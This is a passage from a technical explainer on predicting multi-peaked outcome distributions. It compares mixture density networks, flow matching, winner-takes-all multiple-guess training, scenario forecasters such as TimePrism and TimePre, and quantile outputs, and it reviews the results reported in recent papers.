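In the car example, suppose training has already widened both curves until together they cover all the data, with equal weights and centres at -δ and +δ, where δ is close to 0. Each curve then has nearly half the responsibility for every outcome, so both calculate almost the same average. One round of updating the responsibilities and then moving the centres and widths to their balance points increases δ by a fraction of about 0.65δ², which is 0.65% at δ = 0.1. Starting from 0.01, the centres need roughly 7,600 rounds to reach 0.1, and then fewer than 100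 more to reach 0.5. During those first 7,600 rounds, the loss barely changes and training looks finished.

In this state, called mixture collapse, the components together form a single wide curve, which is little better than the output of a network that predicts one bell curve. Collapse can also happen when one component takes nearly all the weight. The other then has almost no responsibility for any outcome, so its centre hardly moves. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem that every local minimum of the mixture loss combines two patterns: one component covers several true peaks, or several components crowd onto the same peak.

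A component can also become too narrow. If its centre sits exactly on one recorded outcome, its density there is 1/(σ√(2π)), so each tenfold cut in σ adds 2.3 to that example's log-likelihood. This gain has no limit as long as another component covers the remaining outcomes. A network flexible enough to tell its training images apart can fit such narrow peaks for many of them at once. New outcomes then fall outside the peaks, where the density is close to zero.

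Developers mostly prevent this with a floor, a smallest allowed width. The floor has to be smaller than the real spread. A floor of 0.2, for example, would blur the car's peaks, which have a width of 0.1. Dumbre and Dube (2026), in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse*, use a floor together with a temperature schedule, in a network that predicts four properties of a particle jet. The network divides the raw numbers behind the weights by the temperature. At a temperature of 5, weights of 2% and 98% become 31% and 69%, so every component keeps some responsibility early on. The schedule gradually lowers the temperature over the first half of training. They also add a penalty that keeps the predicted spread in line with the actual errors.

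Mixture networks sometimes need careful initialization too. In the z² test of Baattrup and colleagues, the two-curve network matched the flow only with manual initialization.

A mixture needs more network outputs as the number of predicted values, d, grows. With K components, it needs K(1 + 2d) outputs if each component treats the values as independent (a diagonal covariance), and K(1 + d + d(d + 1)/2) if each component represents the correlations between them. For ten components and a 28 × 28 image, that is about 16,000 outputs in the first case and 3.1 million in the second. The number of components needed can grow even faster. If a car passes ten obstacles and chooses left or right at each one independently, the whole trip has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 peaks.

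### Natural-gradient EM

Chen and colleagues start from expectation maximization (EM), the classic algorithm for fitting mixtures. EM alternates between calculating the responsibilities and, with those held fixed, fitting each component to its share of the data, like the rounds in the car example. A network can't do the second step exactly, because all inputs share its parameters, but it can take a gradient step towards the best fit. Chen and colleagues show that this step uses the same gradient as the negative log-likelihood, so switching to EM changes nothing by itself.

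The nGEM method changes how far each component moves. An ordinary gradient step treats a shift of 0.1 in a centre as equally large for every component. A natural gradient step measures the shift by how much it changes the distribution, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two bell curves with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same width σ, this divergence is (μ₁ - μ₂)²/(2σ²), so moving a centre by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 when the width is 1 and 0.5 when the width is 0.1. The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to such a shift.

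The Fisher information of a mixture has no closed formula. But if the component behind each outcome were known, the calculation would split into separate parts, one for each component and one for the weights. The part for a centre is α_k/σ_k². Dividing the ordinary pull by it gives

(ρ_k/α_k)(y - μ_k)

The width has cancelled out, so a wide curve that covers two peaks no longer moves more slowly than a narrow one. The weight has largely cancelled out too, because ρ_k/α_k is the component's density at y divided by the density of the whole mixture. A component that has lost almost all its weight can therefore still move towards nearby outcomes.

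On a test with two well-separated clusters and a learning rate of 0.01, nGEM converged in about 500 steps, while ordinary training took over 5,000. At a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training collapsed. Chen and colleagues measure collapse by the entropy of the weights, which is 0.693 for two equal weights and 0 when one component has all the weight. Ordinary training ended at 0.010, which means the second component had a weight of about 0.1%, while nGEM reached 0.660.

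In a second test, y follows one of two mirrored sine waves with equal probability. nGEM reached an entropy of 0.693 at all three learning rates. Ordinary training averaged 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413 over five runs at each rate, with large variation. These averages are almost exactly what we would see if two, one and two of the five runs had collapsed completely and the rest had succeeded. So ordinary training can work well on this problem, depending on the random start.

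They also trained networks to output an image of a handwritten digit from its label. With three components, nGEM gave sharp digits in different styles, while ordinary training often put all the weight on one component and produced blurry digits. With ten components, nGEM had a better likelihood than ordinary training, but the entropy of its mixture weights was 0.688, about the same as for two equally weighted components. Ten equal weights would give 2.30, so most components still contributed little.

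The results on three small real data sets are less consistent. On the housing data, nGEM had a worse likelihood than ordinary training with three of four optimisers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With the fourth, KFAC, it was worse on the other two data sets, and its RMSE on the robot data was about twice that of ordinary training. They calculate RMSE from the component centre nearest to the outcome, so it is a best-of-K error and makes mixtures look more accurate than they are. nGEM added almost no computing time, taking 9.4 seconds for 10,000 steps against 9.3 for ordinary training.

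nGEM does not remove every cause of collapse. Two identical components still receive identical natural gradients, and rescaling the gradient cannot move a model away from a point where the gradient is zero. The method also assumes diagonal covariances.

### Mixtures against flow matching

The main alternative to a mixture is a model that turns random noise into possible outcomes. Guilhoto and colleagues compared mixture networks with one such method, flow matching, on scientific problems with few outputs, training twelve networks of each kind. They argue that a mixture needs less data than flow matching when the true distribution is close to a sum of a few bell curves, because training only has to fit the curves' weights, centres and widths.

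In the first task, a version of Bishop's inverse problem, the network has to recover x from y, where y = x/2 + 0.7 sin(5x) plus noise. In the second, a particle moves in a plane under gravity and drag towards one of three fixed bodies, and the network predicts its path from its starting position. The third is a saddle-node bifurcation, dx/dt = r + x², in which x either settles at a fixed value or grows without limit, depending on its starting point and on r. The network's only input is the starting point, while r is hidden and takes one of five values.

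On the bifurcation task with 50 training examples, the mixture had a negative log-likelihood of 85.6 and flow matching 691.2. With 10,000 examples, the two were practically equal. The results at other sizes, from a second set of figures in the paper's appendix, are less favourable to the mixture (lower is better):

| Training examples | Inverse sine, mixture | Inverse sine, flow matching | Bifurcation, mixture | Bifurcation, flow matching |
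|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.73 | 16.71 | 87.3 | 665.9 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 50.6 | 16.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.00 | -5.5 | -12.8 |
| 10,000 | -0.04 | -0.05 | -13.9 | -14.0 |

The mixture's advantage is confined to the smallest data sets, except on the inverse sine with a smaller network, where it was ahead at 2,000 examples and above. On the bifurcation task, flow matching was ahead from 200 examples up to 5,000. A score of 87 is about 100 worse than what either method reaches with enough data, so at 50 examples both models are poor, though the mixture is better. The tasks also suit mixtures, since the bifurcation data for each starting point follow a sum of five bell curves, apart from a cap on large values.

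Flow matching instead put too much probability in the gaps between the branches of the inverse sine, even with 10,000 examples. It moves a single connected cloud of noise smoothly towards the outcomes, and a smooth movement cannot split the cloud, so a thin strip of probability remains between the branches. This error barely affects the likelihood, because very few test outcomes fall in the gap, but it matters for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side, because the obstacle is in the gap.

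On the gravity task, the mixture had the better likelihood in all three versions. It scored -32.6 against -30.6 when a single body, picked at random, attracted each particle, and its weights correctly did not depend on the starting position. When all three bodies were present and the recorded starting position was noisy, the weights were uncertain near the centre and clear further out. With exact starting positions, each outcome was predictable, and the components divided the plane into the regions that lead to each body. A flow-matching model does not output these regions directly.

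The fourth task is the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that produce chaotic motion around two lobes. Here Guilhoto and colleagues compared the mixture with a squared-error network instead of flow matching. They trained the networks to predict the next small movement from a noisy position, then ran them step by step to generate long paths. They compared the generated positions with the true ones using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. The discrepancy was 0.00081 for the mixture and 0.0225 for the squared-error network, whose orbits were too large. The mixture's long paths were still too noisy. A recurrent version, which keeps a memory of earlier positions, had a discrepancy of 0.00038 and was the only one to reproduce the shape of the two lobes.

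It is unclear how much of the Lorenz result comes from representing several peaks. The distribution of movements over such a short step may have only one peak, and the experiment did not include a network that outputs a single bell curve, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from random variation alone.

Guilhoto and colleagues limit their claims to problems with up to about 20 outputs and fewer than 10,000 examples, and say that scaling mixtures to large, unstructured outputs remains an open problem. The user also has to choose K, the number of components. On the inverse sine with 1,000 examples, the likelihood improved until K reached about five, then stayed level up to 16. Spare components usually received almost no weight, though sometimes two of them settled on the same branch, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Guilhoto and colleagues recommend choosing too many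 components rather than too few. A mixture needs only one run of the network per prediction, compared with 20 to 100 for a typical flow-matching model, which matters for fast control.

Dumbre and Dube compared mixture and flow-matching networks on a far larger jet dataset, with about 10.8 million pairs. The two networks had almost identical CRPS on individual jets. But when they pooled all jets, the mixture reproduced the overall distribution of every output less accurately than flow matching.

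### Losses that match the overall distribution

Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, try to avoid the instability of mixtures by keeping a single output per input and changing the loss. They want to predict how hard an image is for a classifier, measured as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Many images are either easy or hard, so these values form two peaks, and a network trained with squared error predicts values in between. Their loss is

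g(RMSE) + a g(D) + b g(R), where g(d) = d/(1 + d)

D is the distance between the distribution of predictions and the distribution of outcomes in a training batch, and R is the difference between their ranges. The function g keeps each term between 0 and 1. The best version used the Wasserstein distance for D, with a = 1 and no range term.

For a batch of similar car images, predicting 0 every time gives an RMSE of about 1 and a Wasserstein distance of about 1, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Predicting left for a random half of the images and right for the rest gives an RMSE of 1.42 but a distance near 0, so the loss is about 0.59. The new loss therefore pushes predictions out of the gap between left and right. But the choice of which images get "left" is arbitrary, and the output for any one image doesn't show that the other side was equally likely.

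Baattrup and colleagues likewise object that penalties of this kind can give the predictions the right spread while assigning them to the wrong cases.

Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues tested the loss on 17 data sets. On four image sets with a two-peaked distribution of difficulty, it reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and true distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match, by 45%, from 0.552 to 0.301. A mixture network scored 0.320. The RMSE rose from 1.114 with squared error to 1.208 with this loss, and the mixture network's was 1.254. The outcomes seem to be scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting the average would give an RMSE of about 1. If so, all three models were worse than a constant at rating individual images, and the gain is almost entirely in the overall histogram of predictions.

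They conclude that mixtures are unstable, partly because of their high RMSE. On two synthetic problems, the mixture had an RMSE of 3.82, compared with 2.62 for the best single-prediction models. But a random draw from the true distribution has √2 times the RMSE of the mean, so if they scored draws from the mixture, even a perfectly trained one would have had an RMSE of about 3.7. The new loss had an RMSE of 3.65 on these problems in the version that matched the distribution best. On daily bicycle rentals, the one data set with three peaks, the mixture network had the lowest RMSE and also matched the overall distribution most closely.

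Dumbre and Dube show that a match in overall distribution proves little. They built a sampler that ignores its input and draws from the pooled outcomes of all jets. It reproduced the overall distribution of each output 4 to 22 times more closely than their trained mixture network, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Predicting a learned representation

Some image and video models predict a representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. In a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one encoder network turns the visible part of an image into a list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A predictor, usually trained with a form of squared error, then estimates the second list from the first. The representation can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact texture of grass, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem of averaging.

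The best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean for any target with finite variance, including a learned representation. If z_c represents the visible part of an input and z_t the hidden part, the best prediction of z_t is E[z_t|z_c]. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a photo that shows only part of a dog. The hidden part could belong to several breeds or poses, each with its own representation, and the average of those representations may not correspond to any dog.

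An encoder can avoid the averaging only by dropping whatever the visible part does not determine. If the car's representation leaves out the side on which it passes, the prediction is exact but useless for steering, and if it includes the side, the predictor outputs the midpoint. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has no error, so developers add safeguards, such as updating the second encoder only slowly, to stop the encoder from discarding everything. Some unpredictable information therefore usually remains, and the predictor averages over it.

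Huang tested the effect with 3,000 points on which y follows one of three curves, x² + 0.5, -x² - 0.5 or x³, with equal probability. The squared-error predictor followed their average, x³/3. At x = 1, the curves are at 1.5, -1.5 and 1, while the average is 0.33, about 13 standard deviations of the noise from the nearest curve. A mixture network recovered all three curves, with weights near one third and widths near the true 0.05. In a second test, the curves were sin(3x), -sin(3x) and 0, so the average was always 0. This is a valid outcome, as with the three evenly spaced peaks earlier, though Huang counts it as a failure too. The squared-error predictor still misses the other two curves, and its output doesn't show that they exist.

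This experiment used plain numbers instead of encoder representations, so it doesn't show how much averaging occurs in a JEPA trained on real images, where the encoders may have removed much of the ambiguity.

To address this, Huang fits a mixture to z_c and z_t jointly, then uses a formula to get the distribution of z_t given z_c. A learned target makes this fit harder because the encoders can change the data as well as the curves. In the version with one bell curve, if the training program calculates the covariance from the same batch that it scores, the term that measures how well the curve fits becomes a constant. This leaves only a penalty on the volume of the representations, which the encoders can minimize by shrinking all representations towards zero.

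## What happens when a model makes several guesses and only the best one is trained?

A mixture network describes a whole distribution, but its training can stall or collapse. A simpler approach is to have the network output K guesses. The guesses share most of the network, and K separate final layers, called heads, each turn the shared result into one guess. For the car, two heads could output -1 and +1.

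Adding heads is not enough if training corrects every head towards each recorded outcome. The loss is then the sum of the heads' squared errors. Each term in the sum contains only one head, so every head has the same best guess as a network with a single output. *Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that, under squared error, all the heads converge to the conditional mean. Suppose two heads start at -0.2 and +0.3, and each example moves both a fifth of the way towards its outcome. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.05 after ten examples, and both end up near 0, where the obstacle is.

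### Correcting only the nearest guess

The winner-takes-all loss breaks this tie by making the heads compete. For each training example:

1. The network outputs all K guesses.
2. The training program finds the guess closest to the recorded outcome, called the winner.
3. It corrects the winner and leaves the other guesses alone.

With squared error, and with g_k for the guess of head k, the loss is

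L = min_k (y - g_k)²

According to *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024), this approach was introduced in 2012 as multiple choice learning and was first applied to deep networks in 2016.

The same two heads separate when each example trains only the closer one. Of the four earlier passes, at -1.08, +0.96, +1.03 and -0.94, the first and last update only the left head and the other two update only the right head. After these four examples the heads are at -0.49 and +0.55, and with more training they move to -1 and +1. The expected loss there is 0.01, the variance within one peak, compared with 1.01 for a single guess at 0. If 70% of drivers pass on the right, the heads still end up at -1 and +1, but the conditional mean moves to 0.4.

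### Averages within regions

Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in an Uncertain World*, described where the guesses settle. Any set of guesses divides the possible outcomes into regions, called Voronoi cells, with each cell containing the outcomes that are closer to its guess than to any other. In the car example, the border between the two cells is halfway between the heads. Only outcomes inside a head's cell correct that head, so under squared error its best guess is the average of those outcomes:

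g_k = E[y | y is in cell k]

Like a mixture network, the model still averages the outcomes assigned to each guess, so a guess can fall between two peaks if both are assigned to it. Suppose a third group of drivers passes further to the right, at +2, and all three positions are equally common. The best two guesses are -1 and +1.5, and the second is five standard deviations from the nearest peak. A third head would fix this if training placed one guess at each peak.

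If there are more heads than peaks, several heads share a peak. Four heads for the original car settle at about -1.08, -0.92, +0.92 and +1.08. With many guesses and a single number to predict, the best arrangement makes the density of guesses proportional to the cube root of the probability density. A peak with 10% of the drivers gets about a third of the guesses, and a peak with 1% gets about 18%. This is useful for someone who needs a warning of rare outcomes, but anyone who estimates probabilities by counting guesses will greatly overestimate the rare ones. With d numbers to predict, the exponent is d/(d + 2) instead of one third, so the distortion is smaller for long forecasts.

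### Heads that never win

Suppose one head starts at 3 and the other at 0.3. Practically all the drivers fall below the midpoint, 1.65, so the second head is the closer guess and gets the training. It moves to 0, the overall average, while the first gets practically no corrections. Changes in the shared layers can still move the first head's guess, but nothing pushes it towards the data. The loss stays at 1.01.

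Training can also stop at a poor arrangement even when every head wins sometimes. With the three groups of drivers at -1, +1 and +2, two heads may share the left peak, at -1.08 and -0.92, while the third, at +1.5, covers both groups on the right. Each head is already at the average of its own cell, so training no longer moves it. The loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.01 for one head per peak. This ratio grows without limit as the peaks get narrower, which fits the finding in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning* (Perera, Letzelter and colleagues, 2024) that winner-takes-all training can stop at an arbitrarily poor solution. K-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points, depends on its starting position in the same way.

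Makansi, Ilg and colleagues ran into both problems in 2019 when predicting where pedestrians, cyclists and cars would go next. Their paper, *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, illustrates the problems with eight guesses and three possible outcomes. One guess reaches the third outcome, another gets stuck between the first and second, and the other six never move.

### Relaxed, evolving and annealed training

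The remedies all correct more than one head, at least early in training. The relaxed loss, which Makansi and colleagues credit to Rupprecht and colleagues, gives the losing heads a small share of the correction:

L = (1 - ε)(y - g_win)² + ε/(K - 1) × (sum of the other heads' squared errors)

This slowly pulls the head that started at 3 towards the data until it begins to win the drivers on the right. But the relaxation also moves the final guesses. With two heads and ε = 0.05, the right head gets 5% of its corrections from drivers on the left, so the heads settle at -0.90 and +0.90 instead of -1 and +1. A third head that never wins would get equally weak pulls from both sides and settle at 0. The relaxed loss therefore brings some unused heads into use but leaves others at the average, where they suggest a peak that does not exist.

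Makansi and colleagues proposed evolving winner-takes-all to avoid this. For each example, it equally corrects the k heads whose guesses are nearest the true outcome, and k falls from K to 1 during training. With four heads on the car data, k = 4 brings all the heads close to 0. At k = 2, it corrects the nearest two heads for each driver, so two heads go left and two go right. At k = 1, the heads in each pair spread out to cover their peak. No head is permanently pulled toward distant outcomes, though some may still end up between peaks.

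The comparison used a simulated street crossing with a car and a pedestrian, where the true distribution of positions 20 frames later was known. Each network made 40 guesses, and the test used 54 situations. Dropout, the last method in the table, produces different guesses by randomly switching off parts of one network. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Error of the best guess | Wasserstein distance to the true distribution |
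|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 6.96 | 3.94 |
| Relaxed | 7.94 | 2.82 |
| Evolving | 9.84 | 1.89 |
| Dropout | 41.80 | 3.25 |

Plain winner-takes-all has the lowest best-of-K error, which it is trained to minimise, but it matches the true distribution worst. Even dropout, whose guesses are nearly identical, matches the distribution better. In one example, a pedestrian should wait because a car is entering the crossing. The plain and relaxed versions still spread their guesses for the pedestrian over the crossing, while the evolving version put them at the corner.

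Makansi and colleagues then added a second network that groups the guesses into a mixture of four bell curves, and finally trained both networks together on the mixture's likelihood. On the simulated crossing, this method's Wasserstein distance was 1.57, compared with 1.83 for an ordinary mixture network. On drone videos of a university campus, with forecasts five seconds ahead, its negative log-likelihood was 9.33, compared with 9.71 for the ordinary mixture network. A simpler network that gave every pixel its own probability was almost as good, at 9.35.

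Annealed training, from Perera and colleagues, replaces the choice of a winner with weights that depend on a temperature T. Head k gets the weight

q_k = exp(-ℓ_k/T) / Σ_j exp(-ℓ_j/T)

where ℓ_k is its error on the example. At a very high temperature, all heads get the same correction. As T falls towards zero, the nearest head gets all the weight, which is the winner-takes-all rule. The training program treats the weights as fixed when it calculates the corrections.

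In the car example, two heads stay together at 0 while T is above 2.02, which is twice the variance of the outcomes. Below that, any small difference between them grows. At T = 1, a small difference roughly doubles with every round of corrections, and the heads settle at about -0.96 and +0.96. This also explains why the mixture network described earlier took thousands of rounds to separate its components. A bell curve of width σ corresponds to a temperature of 2σ², and curves wide enough to cover all the data put the mixture exactly at the 2.02 threshold, where differences stop growing.

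*COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) uses annealing to recommend products. A shopper's history may point to several unrelated next purchases. Without annealing, heads that do badly early in training can stay unused permanently. On three categories of Amazon reviews, the model ranked the next product better than earlier recommenders did. Tests against models of the same size indicated that the gain came from the annealed loss rather than the additional heads.

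### How likely is each guess?

Winner-takes-all training gives the same two guesses whether 50% or 99% of drivers pass on the right. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues found a similar problem when each head outputs a probability for every product. They score a product by the highest probability that any head gives it. If two products are both likely, one head can give the first a probability of 1 while another gives the second a probability of 1. Both products then score 1, so the ranking no longer shows which is more probable. The researchers therefore recommend against using too many heads.

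The usual solution is a second output for each head, a score γ_k between 0 and 1. Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues, in *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, developed this for regression. After each example, the score's target is 1 if the head won and 0 if it lost, and the loss for the score is

-log γ_k if head k won, and -log(1 - γ_k) if it lost

This is lowest on average when γ_k equals the probability that the outcome falls in the head's cell. With a 70/30 split, the model outputs -1 with a score of 0.3 and +1 with a score of 0.7. As with a mixture, the average of the guesses, weighted by their scores, is still the conditional mean.

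A list of scored guesses is not yet a density, because it gives every position between the guesses a probability of zero. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues fill in the rest by placing a bell curve of width h on each guess, cutting it off at the borders of its cell and rescaling what remains:

p(y|x) = γ_k N(y; g_k, h²) / V_k, for y in cell k

V_k is the share of the curve that lies inside the cell. After training, the developer picks the h that gives the best likelihood on held-out data. Without the cut, a curve that is too wide puts some of its probability in the neighbouring cell. With h = 1 and the 70/30 split, the uncut curves put only 64% of drivers on the right, while the cut ones put exactly 70% there. The cut does not correct a bad width, though, and at h = 1 both versions still place many cars close to the obstacle.

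They prove that, for any value of h, the estimate approaches the true distribution as the number of guesses grows, provided that training finds the best possible arrangement. This is a strong condition because heads easily get stuck.

On ten standard regression data sets, their winner-takes-all method with five guesses had a better likelihood than a five-component mixture network on four and a worse one on four. In one of the four cases where it was worse, the difference was well within the variation between data splits. The mixture network failed to converge on the remaining two data sets, both large. This is a good result for a method that does not train on likelihood, but it doesn't show that winner-takes-all gives better densities where mixture training works.

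The cut made more difference in a test on locating sounds, with noise deliberately added to the recorded positions. With 25 guesses and h = 1, the negative log-likelihood was 1.22 with the cut and 2.09 without it. At h = 0.3 the two were close, at 1.15 with the cut and 1.23 without it. A fixed grid of 25 bins scored 1.45.

### TimePrism: 625 scenarios with probabilities

A model needs far more guesses to cover a whole forecast than to cover a single number. When outcomes vary freely in d directions, the average squared distance to the nearest of K well-placed guesses falls in proportion to K^(-2/d). For one number, doubling the guesses cuts this distance to a quarter. For 24 independent hourly values, halving it would take 4,096 times as many guesses. Real hourly values are correlated, so the true requirement is lower, but a model still needs many guesses or a way to produce them with little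 computation.

*From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents TimePrism, which splits the recent past into a smooth trend and a remainder that contains the daily pattern. One linear layer, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, predicts 25 possible trends. Another predicts 25 possible patterns, and adding every trend to every pattern gives 625 scenarios. A third layer assigns the scenarios probabilities that sum to 1. The scenarios are trained with the relaxed loss, using ε = 0.01, and the third layer is trained to give the winning scenario a high probability.

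Dai and colleagues tested TimePrism on five public data sets against seven other models, including TimeGrad and TACTiS-2, which draw samples, and TimeMCL, an earlier winner-takes-all forecaster. TimePrism had the best CRPS on four data sets and the lowest best-of-K error on all five. On the exchange-rate data, one TimePrism forecast took about 510,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 1.1 billion for 100 samples from TACTiS-2 and 19 billion for 100 from TimeGrad.

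The best-of-K comparison favours TimePrism, which had 625 attempts against 100 for the sampling models. Dai and colleagues also varied the number of scenarios, which helps to show where the gains come from:

| Scenarios | Solar, CRPS | Solar, best-of-K error | Electricity, CRPS | Electricity, best-of-K error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.266 | 0.409 | 0.733 |
| 16 | 0.137 | 0.307 | 0.414 | 0.911 |
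| 256 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.267 |
| 625 | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.133 | 0.211 |
| Best other model | 0.236 | 0.462 | 0.232 | 0.607 |

On the solar and exchange-rate data, a single linear forecast already beat every other model on both scores, including the best of 100 samples. One scenario cannot represent several futures, so much of the lead there must have another cause, such as a weak fit by the competing models. The electricity data are better evidence for the method, because the single forecast was worse than the best competitor and the method took the lead only with more scenarios.

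TimePrism's best-of-K error was worse with 16 scenarios than with one, even though the 16 could always include the single forecast. This is probably because training picks the best scenario separately for each series, such as each solar plant, while the test picks one scenario for all series together. TimePrism also gives each series its own probabilities, so it does not represent which futures of different series occur together.

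The results also depend on how much history the model receives. In the main tests, TimePrism's input was only as long as the forecast, usually 24 hours. With a longer history, comparable to what the other models used, its CRPS on the solar data rose from 0.084 to 0.224, level with TACTiS-2, and on the traffic data it fell behind TimeGrad. Dai and colleagues suggest that a simple linear model cannot filter out the noise in a long history.

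### TimePre and the problem of scale

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *TimePre* that many heads stop learning when a winner-takes-all model uses linear layers. They attribute this to differences in scale between the series. If one customer uses thousands of kilowatts and another uses five, the large customer's errors decide which head wins, even if that head predicts poorly for everyone else. The same few heads then keep winning.

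TimePre's remedy is to rescale each series in each input window, using a mean and standard deviation that ignore a set share of the highest and lowest values, and to convert the forecasts back afterwards. The trimming stops a single spike from distorting the scale. The rest of the model is a linear layer with 16 heads, each with a score, trained with the relaxed loss.

TimePre had the lowest best-of-16 error on all six data sets, though its lead over TACTiS-2 on Wikipedia page views was negligible. On electricity data, its error was 7,774, compared with 12,693 for TimeMCL with the relaxed loss and 10,335 for TimeMCL with annealing. TimePre also had the lowest CRPS for the total over all series on five of the six data sets, but on traffic it scored 11.81 against 8.68 for the relaxed TimeMCL. The relaxed TimeMCL had a lower best-of-16 error than the annealed version on five data sets, so the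 stronger theory behind annealing did not give it a clear practical advantage here.

With only two guesses, TimePre's error on the electricity data was 9,201, already lower than TimeMCL's with 16. Going from two guesses to 16 lowered TimePre's error by 16%. Most of its lead on this data set therefore seems to come from rescaling and the simpler network rather than from covering more futures. TimePre's error also varied much less between runs. Over five runs with 10 guesses, it averaged 8,066 with a standard deviation of 553, while the relaxed TimeMCL's averaged 17,216 with a standard deviation of 9,112.

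### Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting

Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem about averages of whole trajectories. If the set of valid futures is not convex, meaning that some weighted average of valid futures is not itself valid, then there is a distribution containing only valid futures whose best forecast under squared error is invalid. One such distribution consists of two valid futures whose weighted average is invalid, with the weights as their probabilities. Its conditional mean is that invalid average. The flat forecast for a price that always rises or falls is one example. Other distributions over the same futures may have a valid average.

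The DGF model has K heads that each output a distribution over trajectories. It also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of weights for the heads, instead of fixed weights. For two heads, Dirichlet parameters of 7 and 3 give weights that average 70% and 30% and typically vary by about 14 percentage points. Parameters of 70 and 30 give the same average, but the weights vary by only about 5 points. During training, the model draws several sets of weights and makes a group of forecasts from each. The chance that any one forecast comes from a given head depends only on the average weights, so the Dirichlet distribution mainly affects how training assigns credit.

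DGF uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input and makes the better ones more likely, rather than training only the best one. The reward combines accuracy with how well a forecast matches the recorded slopes, curvature and strength of each frequency. The accuracy reward alone, when based on squared error, still favours the average. Suppose a group contains forecasts of -1, 0 and +1 for the car. If the driver passes at +1, the rewards are -4, -1 and 0, with an average of -1.67. The forecast of 0 beats the group's average whichever side the driver chooses, so training makes it more likely. To prevent collapse, DGF therefore depends on the other reward terms and on a separate bonus for keeping the heads' average trajectories apart. The bonus stops growing once two heads are far enough apart.

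Zhang and colleagues used DGF to adapt Moirai, a forecasting model already trained on many kinds of time series. On electricity data, DGF's MSE averaged 0.157 over forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, compared with 0.169 for the best other way of adapting Moirai. DGF also had a better CRPS on shorter electricity forecasts (0.031 against 0.046), but a worse one on solar data (0.164 against 0.142).

For the MSE tests, DGF uses the centre of its most probable head as its forecast instead of an average over heads. That choice cannot explain the lower MSE, because the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast. The improvement must have another cause, such as better training of the heads.

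In a separate test on traffic data, DGF's average draw had an MSE of 0.295 and its best draw 0.247, compared with 0.407 and 0.353 for ordinary fine-tuning of Moirai. The best draw's MSE was 16% lower than the average draw's for DGF and 13% lower for ordinary fine-tuning. On electricity data, the gaps were 20% and 13%. DGF's forecasts were more accurate overall, but these gaps suggest that they were only slightly more varied.

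## What do quantile and binned outputs show of several peaks?

Mixture networks and sets of competing guesses describe a distribution through a few centres. A network can instead predict quantiles, the values below which a stated share of outcomes falls, or divide the range of outcomes into intervals, called bins, and give each one a probability. Quantiles are now the most common output of large forecasting models.

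### The pinball loss

To learn the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile), a model minimises the pinball loss. If q is the predicted quantile and y the outcome, the loss is

τ(y - q) if y is above q, and (1 - τ)(q - y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 per unit of shortfall and 0.1 per unit of surplus. These are the grid operator's costs from the electricity example, 9 for a missing MW and 1 for an idle one, divided by ten. At τ = 0.5, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

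An outcome above q pulls the prediction up with strength τ, and an outcome below q pulls it down with strength 1 - τ, however far away either one is. Let F(q) be the share of outcomes below q. The average slope of the loss is then

(1 - τ)F(q) - τ(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - τ

The slope is negative while too few outcomes lie below q and positive once too many do, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. F(q) is constant across a gap with no outcomes, so if it equals τ there, every value in the gap minimizes the expected loss.

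Models usually predict several levels at once and average their losses. The average over all levels from 0 to 1, doubled, is the CRPS.

### What the shaded band hides

Nine levels, from 10% to 90%, are the usual choice for pretrained forecasting models, according to Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, a report on a model from Amazon. For the car, the nine quantiles depend on how many drivers pass on the left:

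| Level | 50% on the left | 30% on the left | 5% on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -1.08 | -1.04 | 0.84 |
| 20% | -1.03 | -0.96 | 0.90 |
| 30% | -0.97 | anywhere in the gap | 0.94 |
| 40% | -0.92 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 50% | anywhere in the gap | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 70% | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.13 |

The quantiles are close together at the peaks and far apart between them. In the first column, 30% of the probability lies between -1.08 and -0.92, while the 20% between the 40% and 60% levels spans 1.83. The level at which the quantiles jump also shows how the probability is split between the left and right peaks. In the last column, the left peak doesn't appear because it holds less probability than the lowest level. Chronos-2 predicts 21 levels, including 1% and 5%, and its 1% quantile would be at -1.08 here.

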